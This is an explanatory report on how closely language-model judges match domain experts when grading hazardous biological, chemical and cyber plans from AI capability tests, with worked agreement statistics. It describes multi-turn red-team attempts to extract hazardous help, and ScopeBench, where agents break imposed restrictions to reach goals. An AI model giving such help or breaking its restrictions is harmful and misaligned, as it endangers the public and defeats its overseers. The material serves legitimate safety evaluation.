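# Language-model judges compared with domain experts in grading hazardous plans

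## What does it mean for a judge to agree with an expert?

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, test new models for dangerous capabilities, as do public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Many of these tests concern biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The evaluator asks a model for a plan, or gives it software tools and records what it does, and then decides how useful the result would be to an attacker. A *hazardous plan* is a written procedure, or a record of an agent's actions and the responses it received (a *trajectory*), that would advance an attack if it worked.

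The people best placed to grade hazardous plans are *domain experts*, such as biologists with doctorates or professional penetration testers, who break into computer networks with the owners' permission. Because there are few experts and many plans, evaluators often use a second language model to grade them. This model is called the *judge*, though some authors call it an autograder.

Whether a language-model judge can acceptably replace experts depends on how well its scores match theirs, and "match" can mean several things. A judge can rank the plans in the same order as the experts and still disagree with them about which plans are dangerous. It can also agree with them on 90% of plans and be useless, for example if 90% of the plans are harmless and it calls every plan harmless.

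### Why plans earn points by degree

Pass-or-fail grades do little to distinguish one plan from another, even though a procedure either works or doesn't, because so far nearly all plans fail. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document in which the company published the model's test results, describes a typical case. Biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a demanding virology procedure. The rubric, the written criteria for awarding points, was worth 96 points and included 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

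Nobody wrote a complete protocol, so a pass or fail grade would have given every group zero and shown no difference between the models. The number of critical failures did differ. The twelve people who worked with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, and the ten who worked with the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The best protocol in each group had two, so comparing only the best attempts would also have shown no difference. Both averages were well above Anthropic's threshold for a notable result, which was an average below 1.8. The groups were small, and an earlier trial with a still older model, under slightly different conditions, averaged 5.6, so the averages don't fall consistently with each new release.

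The same point applies to bread recipes. Suppose one recipe has the right flour, yeast and proving time but sets the oven to 60 degrees, while another consists only of the words "mix and bake". Neither yields bread, but the first needs only one correction. Evaluators want to know when a model gets that close to a working plan, preferably before it can produce one. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, an account of AISI's own testing, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen therefore recommend writing criteria for partially correct answers as well as correct ones, because partial credit gives an early signal of where capabilities are heading.

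Some graded scales are not sums of points. In the Mythos Preview tests, experts also rated the model's help from 0 (no better than textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could provide), and the feasibility of the resulting plans from 0 to 3. AISI's *LLM judges on trial*, which introduces a statistical method for assessing judges, lists three types of scale: pass or fail, an ordered scale such as 1 to 10, and a count, such as the number of mistakes. A measure of agreement that suits one type of scale can mislead on another.

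### Why expert grading is slow and costly

Plans of this kind are long. In an earlier series of Anthropic trials, participants spent up to two days drafting one, and biodefence experts then graded the results using a detailed rubric. Shorter tests are hard to grade because they produce so many answers. AISI asks hundreds of open-ended questions that call for answers of 100 to 400 words, and it typically collects five answers to each because a model's output varies from one run to the next. With 200 questions and five answers per question from each model, testing ten models produces 10,000 answers. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, who typically use graders with doctorates in the relevant subject, conclude that having experts grade everything is too expensive and slow to be practical.

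*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, reports the time and cost of grading by humans and by a language model. The human graders were research assistants, not experts, and had taken at most an introductory college course in biology. Each needed about four hours to grade 48 answers to specialised biology questions, at a cost of $240. GPT-4.1 graded the same answers in 16 seconds for about 16 cents. Three doctoral biologists, who presumably charge more than research assistants, had graded every one of those answers to produce the scores that the study used as its standard.

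The resources a test requires also affect whether it is run. For Claude Opus 5, in July 2026, Anthropic ran only automated biology tests. It left out expert red teaming (in which specialists probe a model for dangerous help) and other "resource-intensive evaluations requiring human participants", on the grounds that the model did not exceed the capabilities of one it had already assessed. That reason is defensible, but it means a release decision can rest on automated scores without new expert ratings.

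### What goes into a judge and what comes out

The evaluator writes a prompt template, and a program fills in the task, the answer and the rubric. The judge then generates a justification and a score.

Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen print the template that AISI used. It casts the judge as a scientific helper evaluating an answer from "a scientist". The judge must reason step by step and then give one of four grades: correct, partially correct, incorrect (which includes critically misleading answers), or no answer (for refusals). The template includes two graded examples. The judge must also treat the marking guidance as exhaustive and use no outside information when it marks an answer correct, though it should accept synonyms and longer wordings with the same meaning.

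Suppose the rubric for the bread recipe gives a point for a proving time of one to two hours, and the recipe says ninety minutes. The judge awards the point. If the recipe also calls for a cupful of salt and the rubric doesn't mention salt, a judge that follows its instructions takes nothing off. Under a template like AISI's, the judge compares a text with a list, so the rubric's writers have to decide in advance what would make a plan work, as far as they can foresee what people and models will write.

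Three choices in the design of a judge affect how its results read:

- In *pointwise* grading the judge scores one answer on a scale. In *pairwise* grading it picks the better of two. A preference between two plans is no help in deciding whether either is dangerous, and often there is no natural pair to compare, so tests of hazardous plans mostly need pointwise grading.
- The judge can read the whole rubric at once and return one score, or it can work through a *checklist*, deciding yes or no on each item separately, after which a program adds up the points. Checklists look more rigorous. Dev and colleagues found no consistent gain from them, except perhaps with small models.
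- Some judges also receive a *reference answer*. The human annotators in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), a study of judges on factual questions, had to decide only whether the generated answer contained the reference answer. That works for a question with one right answer. A plan with many workable routes has no single reference, so the rubric has to do the job, and a judge with neither must fall back on whatever it knows about the field.

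### Agreement on categories

To test a judge, evaluators have experts grade some of the same answers. The expert score, or the average of several experts' scores, is the *reference score*. It only approximates the truth, because experts disagree and make mistakes. The rubric is also an approximation. For example, Anthropic acknowledges in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the automatic scoring on one of its biology tests may pass some designs that would not work and exclude some valid ones. Everything below measures how closely a judge reproduces the reference score, which a judge could do perfectly while repeating the experts' errors.

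The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of plans that the judge and the expert put in the same category. It is very misleading when one category is rare. Suppose experts classify 10 of 100 plans as hazardous, and a judge classifies all 100 as harmless. Agreement is 90%, even though the judge missed every hazardous plan.

Cohen's kappa deals with this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

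$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if both graders handed out labels at random while keeping to their usual proportions. In the example the judge says "harmless" 100% of the time and the experts 90% of the time, so they would coincide on "harmless" in $1.0 \times 0.9 = 0.9$ of cases. On "hazardous" they would coincide in $0 \times 0.1 = 0$. That makes $p_e = 0.9$, and

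$$\kappa = \frac{0.9 - 0.9}{1 - 0.9} = 0.$$

Another judge might flag all ten hazardous plans and wrongly flag ten harmless ones. Its agreement is also 90%, so an evaluator with only the percentages could not distinguish it from the previous judge. But $p_e$ falls to $0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.74$, and kappa is about 0.62.

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and negative values are worse than chance. *Replacing Judges with Juries* counts anything above 0.8 as strong and above 0.6 as moderate, but notes that opinions on these thresholds vary. The gap between kappa and raw agreement also appears in real data. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), which used older models and harmless text, the best judges matched the human ratings 79% of the time, while kappa between humans and models ranged from 0.34 to 0.44.

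Kappa depends on how common each category is. Suppose a judge grades 100 plans, missing five hazardous ones and wrongly flagging five harmless ones. Kappa is 0.44 if ten of the plans are hazardous and 0.80 if fifty are. Statisticians call high agreement with low kappa the kappa paradox, and *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2025) advises checking each category's contribution separately. In tests of hazardous plans, where truly dangerous answers may be rare, kappas from two different sets of plans are therefore not directly comparable.

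Plain kappa also treats every disagreement alike, so a judge who gives 4 where the expert gave 5 is counted as being as wrong as one who gives 1. On ordered scales, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large gaps more than small ones, or Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that can do the same. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen prefer alpha and report typical values of 0.75 to 0.90 for AISI's finished question sets.

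### Agreement on scores

When grades are numbers, the natural thing to ask is how far apart they are. The mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's score $j_i$ and the reference score $r_i$ over $n$ answers:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |j_i - r_i|$$

Dividing the average error by the length of the scale gives the *normalised* error, which lets us compare a test marked out of 6 with one marked out of 100. On school essays, a harmless test case, Dev and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 had a normalised error of 0.134, meaning it missed the experts' score by about 13% of the scale on average. Nonexpert humans missed by about 16%.

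The *offset* is the same average without the absolute value signs, which equals the judge's mean score minus the experts' mean score. A judge that is 10 points too high on every answer has the same mean absolute error, 10, as one that is 10 too high on half the answers and 10 too low on the other half, but the first has an offset of 10 and the second has an offset of zero. An evaluator can average away the scattered errors by grading more answers, but doing so only measures the constant error more precisely.

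*Rank correlation* measures how similarly two graders order the answers, ignoring the size of the scores. Its usual form, Spearman's rho, replaces each grader's scores with ranks (lowest, second lowest and so on) and correlates the ranks. It is 1 if both graders put the answers in the same order and −1 if one order reverses the other. Many studies instead report Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves and measures how close they lie to a straight line when one grader's are plotted against the other's. Adding 20 points to all of a judge's scores changes neither correlation.

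Five invented plans, each marked out of 100, show what this can hide. Suppose an evaluator treats any plan scoring 60 or more as dangerous.

| Plan | Experts | Judge | Difference | 60 or more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 45 | +25 | neither |
| B | 35 | 55 | +20 | neither |
| C | 50 | 70 | +20 | judge only |
| D | 60 | 75 | +15 | both |
| E | 80 | 95 | +15 | both |
| Average | 49 | 68 | +19 | |

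The judge and the experts rank the plans in the same order, so Spearman's rho is 1, and Pearson's correlation is above 0.99. But the judge's scores are offset from the experts' by 19 points, and it flags three plans where the experts flag two. With the line at 40, the disagreement would be larger, because the judge would flag five plans and the experts three. An offset in the other direction would be more worrying, because the judge would then let through plans that the experts consider dangerous.

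One measure can register both order and level. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is a ratio, as Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, explain: the variance of interest, here the real differences between plans, divided by the total variance. In the absolute-agreement form,

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_v^2}$$

where $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance between plans, $\sigma_c^2$ the variance between the graders' average levels, and $\sigma_v^2$ the leftover noise. A constant difference between judge and experts makes $\sigma_c^2$ larger and so pulls the ICC down. There is also a consistency form, which omits $\sigma_c^2$ and therefore ignores constant differences. For the five plans in the table the consistency form gives 0.98 and the absolute-agreement form 0.70. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both when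 they diverge, since a consistency value above the absolute-agreement value is itself the sign of a systematic error. It follows that an ICC whose form the researchers don't state is hard to interpret.

A judge with a lower correlation can even be the better one. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of judges on factual answers, gives two hypothetical cases. One judge always scores 0.3 points below the human graders and has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. The other varies the way a human grader does and has a correlation of 0.88 and a kappa of 0.79. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collects 13 medical studies with judge-expert correlations from 0.40 to 0.94 and warns that correlation and agreement need to be interpreted separately. Even a correlation of 0.94 doesn't show whether a judge scores consistently higher or lower than the experts.

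It is not hard to report enough for a reader to work out most of what a judge is good for. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark for defensive work after a cyber break-in, does so with four facts: a correlation of 0.96, a weighted kappa of 0.94, a mean absolute error of 0.15 points, and that its judges were slightly stricter than the human expert.

### Ranking models and drawing a line

Evaluators sometimes use the scores to find out which of several models is the most capable, or whether a new model is better than the last one. A judge that gives every model 19 points too many doesn't affect these comparisons, because the differences between models stay the same. Averages over many answers also vary less than single grades. *Judging the Judges* (2025) compared automatic graders of search results and found that most put the search systems in much the same order, although the graders' average scores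 and kappas varied widely.

This holds only if the offset is the same for every model. A judge that gives extra points for one model's writing style can change the ranking, so Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen check for bias separately from reliability. For each source of answers, including humans, they compare the share of answers that experts mark correct with the share that the judge marks correct.

At other times the question is whether a model has crossed a threshold, which depends on its absolute score. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 on two long virology tasks as notable. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.802 on one and 0.872 on the other. Claude Mythos 5.1, two months later, scored 0.81 and 0.87. However the tasks were scored, an offset of 0.002 would be enough to change the verdict on the 0.802, and a rank correlation would not reveal that offset even if computed to three decimal places. The 0.872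 would stay above the threshold even with an offset of 0.07. The offset an evaluator can tolerate therefore depends on how close the score is to the threshold, and no general standard for a "good" judge can set it in advance.

If the threshold is itself a score that the same judge gave to human experts' answers, an offset in the judge's scores shifts the threshold and the model's score together, so the judge only needs to rank the answers correctly. This works only if the judge treats human and machine writing alike, which evaluators need to check separately. If the threshold is a fixed number, evaluators need absolute agreement between judge and experts, or at least a measured offset that they can correct for.

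The distinction between consistency and absolute agreement predates language-model judges. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* (2018), a paper on how people rate photographs, notes that consistent graders are enough for picking out the highest and lowest faces, but that selecting faces above a predefined score requires absolute agreement. The same distinction applies to grading hazardous material. In *FUSE*, by Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), the judge largely kept the experts' order but scored roughly 18 to 24 points too high out of 100, so they use it to rank models and not to measure absolute risk.

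## How closely do judges match experts on biological and chemical plans?

The little public evidence on hazardous material comes from FUSE, two RAND reports, and a chemistry study in which researchers deliberately put errors into answers. Together, FUSE and the second RAND report compare judges with specialists on 218 items. None of their judges is newer than GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. The results range from an average error of about 4% of the scale, for GPT-4.1 grading agents that tried to order DNA, to an offset of almost a quarter of the scale, for a smaller model grading conversations about chemical and biological hazards.

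### Three experts and GPT-4o-mini

Jin and colleagues built FUSE to compare 12 commercial models on chemical and biological misuse, and two of its tests need a judge. In the defence test, a second model presses the model under test for hazardous help over five rounds of conversation, and the judge scores how well the model resisted. In the harm test, the model gets a single open-ended question, and if it doesn't refuse, the judge scores how complete, practical and novel the answer is. Each test has four criteria worth up to 25 points each, so scores run from 0 to 100.

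A high defence score indicates a safer response, in which the model revealed little, but a high harm score indicates a more dangerous one, which would be more useful to an attacker.

The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model that OpenAI released in July 2024. Three experts in chemical and biological safety checked it by independently scoring 50 defence transcripts and 50 harm answers. Their score sheets left out the name of the model under test and the judge's score.

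| | Defence | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A high score means | a safer model | a more dangerous answer |
| Experts' average | 58.7 | 42.0 |
| Judge's average | 82.5 | 60.4 |
| Offset | +23.8 | +18.4 |
| Rank correlation | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| ICC (absolute agreement) | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Range for about 95% of differences | −28 to +75 | −14 to +50 |

The judge scores about 20 points higher than the experts. For harm, this errs on the side of caution, because it makes answers look more dangerous than the experts think they are. Inflated defence scores are the worse mistake for a safety test, because they make models look safer than the experts think they are.

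The rubric's levels give an idea of how much the 23.8-point gap in defence scores matters. The experts' defence scores averaged just under 15 of the 25 points per criterion, in the band for a defence that broke in some rounds. The judge's averaged about 21, near the top of the band for a robust defence that loosened slightly. On harm, the experts averaged close to the level for textbook material, and the judge was one level higher.

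One expert was noticeably stricter than the other two, but this does not fully explain why the judge scored higher than the experts. The judge's average was about 20 points above the most lenient expert's on defence and 14 points above on harm. The experts also agreed with one another (ICCs of 0.91 and 0.85) much more closely than the judge agreed with them. Incomplete texts do not explain the gap either. Seven defence transcripts had originally lost part of their text, but when Jin and colleagues restored and re-scored them, no total moved by more than 8 points.

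The rank correlations are more encouraging, but 50 items are too few to estimate them precisely. The 95% interval runs from 0.62 to 0.88 for defence and from 0.38 to 0.79 for harm. The harm interval is so wide that the judge could be either quite a good guide to which answers are worse than others or a poor one.

The last row of the table shows how far the judge's score for a single item may be from the experts' average. For a defence transcript, it could plausibly be anywhere from 28 points below to 75 points above. Subtracting the 23.8-point offset from every score would centre these errors on zero but leave their spread unchanged. Calculating from the published figures, I estimate that this correction would raise the ICC only to roughly 0.65 for defence and 0.70 for harm, so a good part of the disagreement is scatter rather than a constant offset.

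### Where the judge goes wrong

The experts also gave each item a verdict of safe, borderline or unsafe, and the median offset differs a lot between verdicts.

| Experts' majority verdict | Defence offset | Harm offset |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | +3.5 | +31.7 |
| Borderline | +33.2 | +25.5 |
| Unsafe | +46.0 | +2.3 |

The judge's defence scores are close to the experts' for models that held out but far too high for models that gave way. If the experts gave a failed defence 30 points, a typical judge's score would be about 76. An evaluator who looked only at the judge's score could easily count that transcript as a success.

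Sorting by the experts' verdicts exaggerates this pattern somewhat. Some transcripts are in the "unsafe" group partly because the experts happened to score them low, and a low expert score makes the gap look bigger. Sorting by the judge's own verdicts should have the opposite effect, yet Jin and colleagues still found the same pattern. The average offset was +17 on the 31 transcripts the judge called safe, +31 on the 11 borderline ones and +40 on the 8 unsafe ones. So the problem on defence looks real, although eight transcripts is a small group.

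Those figures also show that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, could score a transcript leniently without giving it a lenient verdict, because it didn't derive the verdict from the total points. In one published example, it labelled a transcript unsafe but still awarded it 54 points out of 100. Its verdicts agreed only moderately with the experts' (a kappa of 0.52 on 49 transcripts), but an evaluator using FUSE's defence test to screen for failures would still benefit from reading the verdict as well as the points.

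On harm, Jin and colleagues observe that the judge's scores are closest to the experts' on the most harmful content. That is reassuring if the worry is missed dangers, but it may only reflect a tendency to give high marks. In both tests, the judge is closest to the experts where the experts' scores are high. A judge that gave fairly high marks to almost everything would produce the same pattern, because its scores would be about right for strong defences and dangerous answers and too high for weak defences and harmless answers. GPT-4o-mini did better than that, since its ranking has some relation to the experts', but the small offset on the most harmful answers is weak evidence that it recognised what made them harmful. The judge gave no verdicts on harm, so the check that worked for defence can't be used here.

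Many of the harm questions also cover fairly ordinary science. Of the 200 in the full set, 84 came from a benchmark on laboratory safety, 66 from one on standard laboratory protocols, and only 50 from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. If the calibration sample has a similar mix, the harm result mostly reflects how GPT-4o-mini grades dual-use laboratory knowledge, and relatively few of the plans would alarm a weapons specialist.

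Jin and colleagues use the judge only to rank models, and even that ranking is fragile on harm. The 12 models' average harm scores lie within 8.6 points of one another, less than half the offset. GPT-4o-mini also favoured answers from other GPT models more than the alternative judges did.

The five alternative judges came from five other model families. Changing the judge hardly affects the ranking on defence, where GPT-4o-mini's order of the 12 models correlates at 0.99 with the order from the other five judges' average. On harm, the correlation is 0.78. On individual harm answers, the other judges' correlations with GPT-4o-mini ranged from 0.42 to 0.58, lower than the 0.63 between GPT-4o-mini and the experts, though on a different and larger sample. Judges that disagree this much can't all be close to the experts. Jin and colleagues compared only GPT-4o-mini with the experts, so one of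 the others may have matched them considerably better.

### RAND's claim of parity

RAND reached a more favourable conclusion a year earlier. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models for protocols for common laboratory techniques that could also be used in work on stand-ins for biological threats, and a judge graded the protocols. According to the summary of their findings, the judge was on par with human experts in "preliminary investigations".

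According to the same summary, a decisive conclusion would need a more rigorous study of the judge's accuracy. The claim also applies only to scoring with the authors' own rubrics, so it doesn't cover flaws the rubrics left out.

Dev and colleagues, also at RAND, then tested several judges on 48 question-and-answer pairs from that earlier work. They used the average of three doctoral biologists' grades as the reference score. Each question has its own rubric of 1 to 22 items, each worth one point with no partial credit.

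GPT-4.1's scores had a normalised mean absolute error of 0.120 against the biologists' average (95% interval 0.086 to 0.163), or 1.2 points on a ten-item rubric. The other judges had larger errors, at 0.131 for GPT-4o, 0.152 for GPT-4.1 mini, 0.175 for GPT-4o mini and 0.263 for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The main reason for caution about this result is that all 48 answers came from Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023. A weak model's answer tends to fail by leaving things out, and a judge needs little knowledge of biology to notice that an item on a list is missing. A strong model's answer will mention nearly everything on the list, and its errors will be in the details. The protocols in Anthropic's Mythos Preview trial are much closer to what evaluators now have to grade. Another reason for caution is that the judge's offset in FUSE changed by more than 40 points between safe and unsafe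 transcripts, so a judge that does well on one part of the range may do badly on another.

The answers also aren't full plans. UK AISI points out that short questions don't test whether a model can reason and plan well enough to guide a person through a complex experiment. Similarly, a judge's accuracy on separate answers doesn't show that it can follow a whole procedure and notice, for example, that step 9 conflicts with step 3.

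### Grading agents that order DNA

RAND's other biology test was closer to a complete task. Seven models, acting as agents, each made ten attempts to obtain a DNA sequence through a supplier's ordering interface. Biologists with doctorates graded the 70 trajectories from 0 to 6 by how far the agent got. GPT-4.1's grades had a normalised error of 0.038, or about a quarter of a point on that scale.

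GPT-4.1's low error could mean that it is an excellent judge or that nearly all the runs deserved the same score. Another result in the same study helps distinguish the two. When Dev and colleagues used software to rewrite the judge's prompt automatically, four different models all had an error of exactly 0.188, with identical test statistics. The most likely explanation is that all four gave every run the same score. If so, a judge could get an error of roughly 0.188 on this test without reading anything. GPT-4.1's error was a fifth of that, so it was clearly using information from the transcripts.

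The task probably helped the judge. When an agent submits an order, the trajectory includes the system's response, so the judge can often see what worked. A written protocol includes no such response, so the judge has to work out what would happen if someone followed it.

Only one biologist graded each run, so the judge's errors can't be separated from that biologist's habits. FUSE's strictest expert gave scores on defence that averaged about 11 points out of 100 below those of the other two. If one of RAND's graders was similarly strict, a judge that closely matched that grader's scores would have reproduced the strictness too.

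GPT-4o mini was a judge in both FUSE and RAND's tests. In RAND's tests, its error on the biology answers was almost one and a half times GPT-4.1's, though the intervals overlap. On the DNA runs its error was nearly three times as large, 0.105 against 0.038, and the intervals don't overlap. FUSE therefore used a judge that was clearly not the best available even in 2025, and a stronger one might well have had smaller offsets. The two studies used different rubrics and answers, so we can't say how much smaller the offsets might have been.

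### The comparison with nonexperts

The three research assistants who graded the same 48 biology answers had an average error of 0.187, while GPT-4.1 had an average error of 0.134 over the three runs used in this comparison. The difference of 5.3 percentage points is statistically significant when the assistants' scores are pooled.

But some assistants may be better graders than others, so Dev and colleagues repeated the analysis with controls for the individual grader. The difference shrank to 1.5 points, with a standard error of 2.1, and was no longer significant. The baseline error in this analysis is 0.137, which suggests that at least one assistant graded about as accurately as GPT-4.1 and that the others raised the average error.

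This doesn't show that GPT-4.1 and the assistants are equally good. By the study's calculation, the test could reliably detect only a difference of 8 percentage points or more, so it would probably have missed a real difference of 3 or 4. Three people are also too few to represent nonexperts in general. According to the report's appendix, the assistants were free to look things up or use AI tools, so the comparison may not be between a model and unaided people.

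Doing as well as a research assistant is easier than doing as well as a biologist. Whether an error of 0.120 amounts to parity with experts depends on how far each biologist's scores were from the average of the other two. If that distance was also about 0.12, the judge was as good as another biologist, but if it was 0.04, the judge was three times as far off. Dev and colleagues suggest using judges to replace or supplement *nonexpert* graders, and they encourage developers to validate a judge against domain experts before using it.

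Another result in RAND's report could be mistaken for evidence about weapons expertise. It comes from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation and harassment. GPT-4.1 had an error of 0.098 when grading 596 answers from 24 models. Three people had marked whether the model performed the requested behaviour in each answer, and the sum of their marks gave a reference score from 0 to 3.

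The HarmBench marks record whether a model complied with a request. If someone asks for a bread recipe and the model gives one with the oven at 60 degrees, anyone can see that the model complied, but evaluators need experts to judge whether the recipe works. The HarmBench result is good evidence that GPT-4.1 can tell when a model has complied, but it provides almost no evidence about whether GPT-4.1 can tell a workable hazardous plan from an unworkable one.

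### When the averages agree and the answers don't

Researchers have compared more recent judges with experts on harmless laboratory work. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that corrects faulty laboratory protocols and turns them into instructions for robots and people. The team tested the correction step on 2,000 protocols, each with one introduced error, and on 259 protocols with natural errors from student teams in a synthetic biology competition. GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro judged the repairs, giving 2 points for a full repair, 1 for a partial one and 0 for a failure. Li and colleagues averaged the two judges' scores and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 100.

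In an audit that was large for this field, eight biologists, each with three to five years of research or laboratory experience, re-scored 30% of the responses. Two of them independently graded each response without knowing which model had produced it or what score the judges had given it. Across the repair task and three others, the difference between the experts' and judges' average scores ranged from −1.6 to +1.8 points.

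That result is far better than FUSE's 18 to 24 points, but it is based on averages. A judge can match the experts' average and still grade every item wrong. For example, if experts grade four repaired bread recipes 2, 2, 0 and 0, and a judge grades them 0, 0, 2 and 2, both averages are 1.

Nobody would expect a judge to be that perverse. But quite ordinary errors also vanish in large averages. For any one model, 30% of the 2,000 protocols is 600 responses. One step on the scale, say from a partial repair to a full one, is worth 50 points after conversion. If the judges were typically a whole step away from the experts on single responses, too high as often as too low, the two averages would still typically differ by only

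$$\frac{50}{\sqrt{600}} \approx 2 \text{ points.}$$

So the audit shows that the judges had no large offset, but it can't show whether they were reliable on individual repairs.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark on planning experiments, shows that a judge can agree with experts more closely on models' average scores than on single pieces of reasoning. For one of the skills it tests, predicting results, two experts scored a set of models' reasoning. When the scores for each model were averaged, the judge's rank correlations with the two experts were 0.86 and 0.92. On single pieces of reasoning they were 0.59 and 0.72, which isn't bad, since the two experts correlated with each other at only 0.65. But someone who saw only the averaged results would think the judge's individual scores were much more reliable than they are.

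The small offset in *LabCompiler* shouldn't be credited entirely to newer models, because its judges also had an easier job than FUSE's. For each faulty protocol, they had a correct version to compare the repair with, while FUSE's judge had no reference answer and had to estimate how practical an answer was. *LabCompiler*'s material was also harmless. Isolating the effect of a better model would require comparing old and new judges with the same experts on the same hazardous answers, and no such comparison is available.

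### Frontier judges on other expert work

High agreement can also hide missed failures. *BIABench* (2026) tests agents on analyzing microscope images, which is again harmless work, and uses Anthropic's Sonnet 5 as its judge. A cell biologist answered the same rubric items without seeing the judge's decisions. On the items marked as critical, the two agreed 97% of the time, but kappa was only 0.52.

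The biologist marked 8 of 221 critical items as failed, and the judge caught four of them. The published figures imply that the judge also failed about three items that the biologist had passed. With so few failures, the estimate is very uncertain, and a judge that caught half in this sample might catch three quarters in the next. Still, a judge that misses half the critical failures in a hazardous plan would make the plan look more workable than it is. That would err on the side of caution, like FUSE's offset on harm. It would also make the scores less useful for detecting when a model first produces a plan with no critical failures, because plans with one or two would look the same.

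The closest thing to a harmless chemistry test covers the rules for shipping dangerous goods by sea. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash judged models' answers, and two specialists then reviewed its assessments. One accepted 74% of them and the other 71%. Agreement was this low even though the rules are written down in a code that anyone can consult. The specialists could also see the judge's assessments as they worked, which usually makes people more likely to agree than if they graded from scratch.

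Other developers check one judge against another. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which asks models to adapt published laboratory protocols, uses GPT-5.6 Terra as its judge and found no significant difference in scoring between two grader models, so the results don't depend much on which of the two does the grading. But two models trained on similar text can make the same grading mistakes, so they may agree with each other even when a biologist would disagree with both.

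### The missing comparison

There appears to be no public comparison between experts and a judge from the 2026 generation of frontier models in grading hazardous biological and chemical plans. The organisations best placed to make one have instead published comparisons of how well models and experts answer questions. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a pre-release model in April 2026 with its biological content filters switched off, and the model exceeded all expert scores on a set of knowledge tests. UK AISI reports that models first reached its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and later exceeded it by up to 60%.

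Both results compare models with experts at answering questions, so they don't show how closely a model's grades match an expert's. A model that outscores biologists on a test may not be able to grade like one, and if a judge graded the open-ended answers, the model's higher score depends partly on that judge. The alpha values that Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen give for AISI's question sets are encouraging, but they are a general range for short answers, and an outsider can't tell from them how well a particular current model grades a long plan.

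The public studies also didn't use reasoning models as judges. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and Dev and colleagues excluded them because they cost more, took longer and made results harder to reproduce. FUSE used GPT-4o-mini, which isn't a reasoning model. A judge that can check a procedure step by step might do much better on long plans than the judges in these studies, but it might also find more reasons to give a plausible answer the benefit of the doubt.

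Filling the gap shouldn't require many new expert hours. FUSE used three experts and 100 items, and RAND's biology test used three biologists and 48 answers. Anthropic already has long plans that biodefence experts have graded with detailed rubrics. Running a current judge on them would take a few hours at most, and the company could publish the offset, the rank correlation and the error on individual plans without revealing anything about the plans.

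## How closely do judges match experts on cyber operations?

In many cyber tests, a simple program can decide whether an attack worked, without a judge or an expert. The usual format is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the agent has to break into a practice machine and passes if it submits the string of text (the flag) hidden there. In other tests, a program checks whether the agent changed something on the target system. Evaluators can't check a hazardous biological protocol this way, because they can't safely carry it out.

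But checking for a flag doesn't show how far an unsuccessful agent got, or how a successful one reached the goal. The second point matters in *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from 30 security tasks. Agents attempt each task both without restrictions and with a set of restrictions they must break to reach the goal. Reaching the goal therefore shows capability in the unrestricted version and disobedience in the restricted one. A fixed program grades the unrestricted runs, while the restricted runs go through two separate arms of grading.

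Most comparisons between judges and human graders in this field come from puzzles and practice networks, where agents use real attack techniques without harming anyone. One comparison comes from defensive work.

### Partial progress

The case for partial credit is as strong in cyber operations as in biology. Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) introduced DeepRed, a set of ten capture-the-flag challenges, in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* In preliminary tests, no agent captured the final flag in any challenge, so the researchers split each one into checkpoints, yes-or-no milestones taken from published solutions. They then tested ten agents. The best completed 35% of the checkpoints on average, and the worst completed 5%.

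The logs are too long for many models to grade directly, so DeepRed has one model condense each log into a step-by-step summary and another use the summary to mark each checkpoint as passed or failed. To test this method, Al-Kaswan and colleagues had four human raters mark 60 logs, with two raters per log, without knowing which model had produced each one. The raters agreed at a kappa of 0.78. The researchers then tried every combination of three summarisers and four judges, and calculated the average kappa between each combination and the human raters.

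| Judge | Summary by Gemini 3 Flash | Summary by GPT-4.1 Nano | Summary by Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.38 | −0.26 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.71 | 0.57 | −0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.66 | −0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.49 | 0.19 | −0.11 |

The best combination of summariser and judge came close to the agreement between humans. The choice of summariser mattered at least as much as the choice of judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best judge in the table when it read Gemini's summaries and worse than chance when it read Grok's. Grok 4.1 Fast could evidently handle the material, because it scored 0.71 as a judge of Gemini's summaries.

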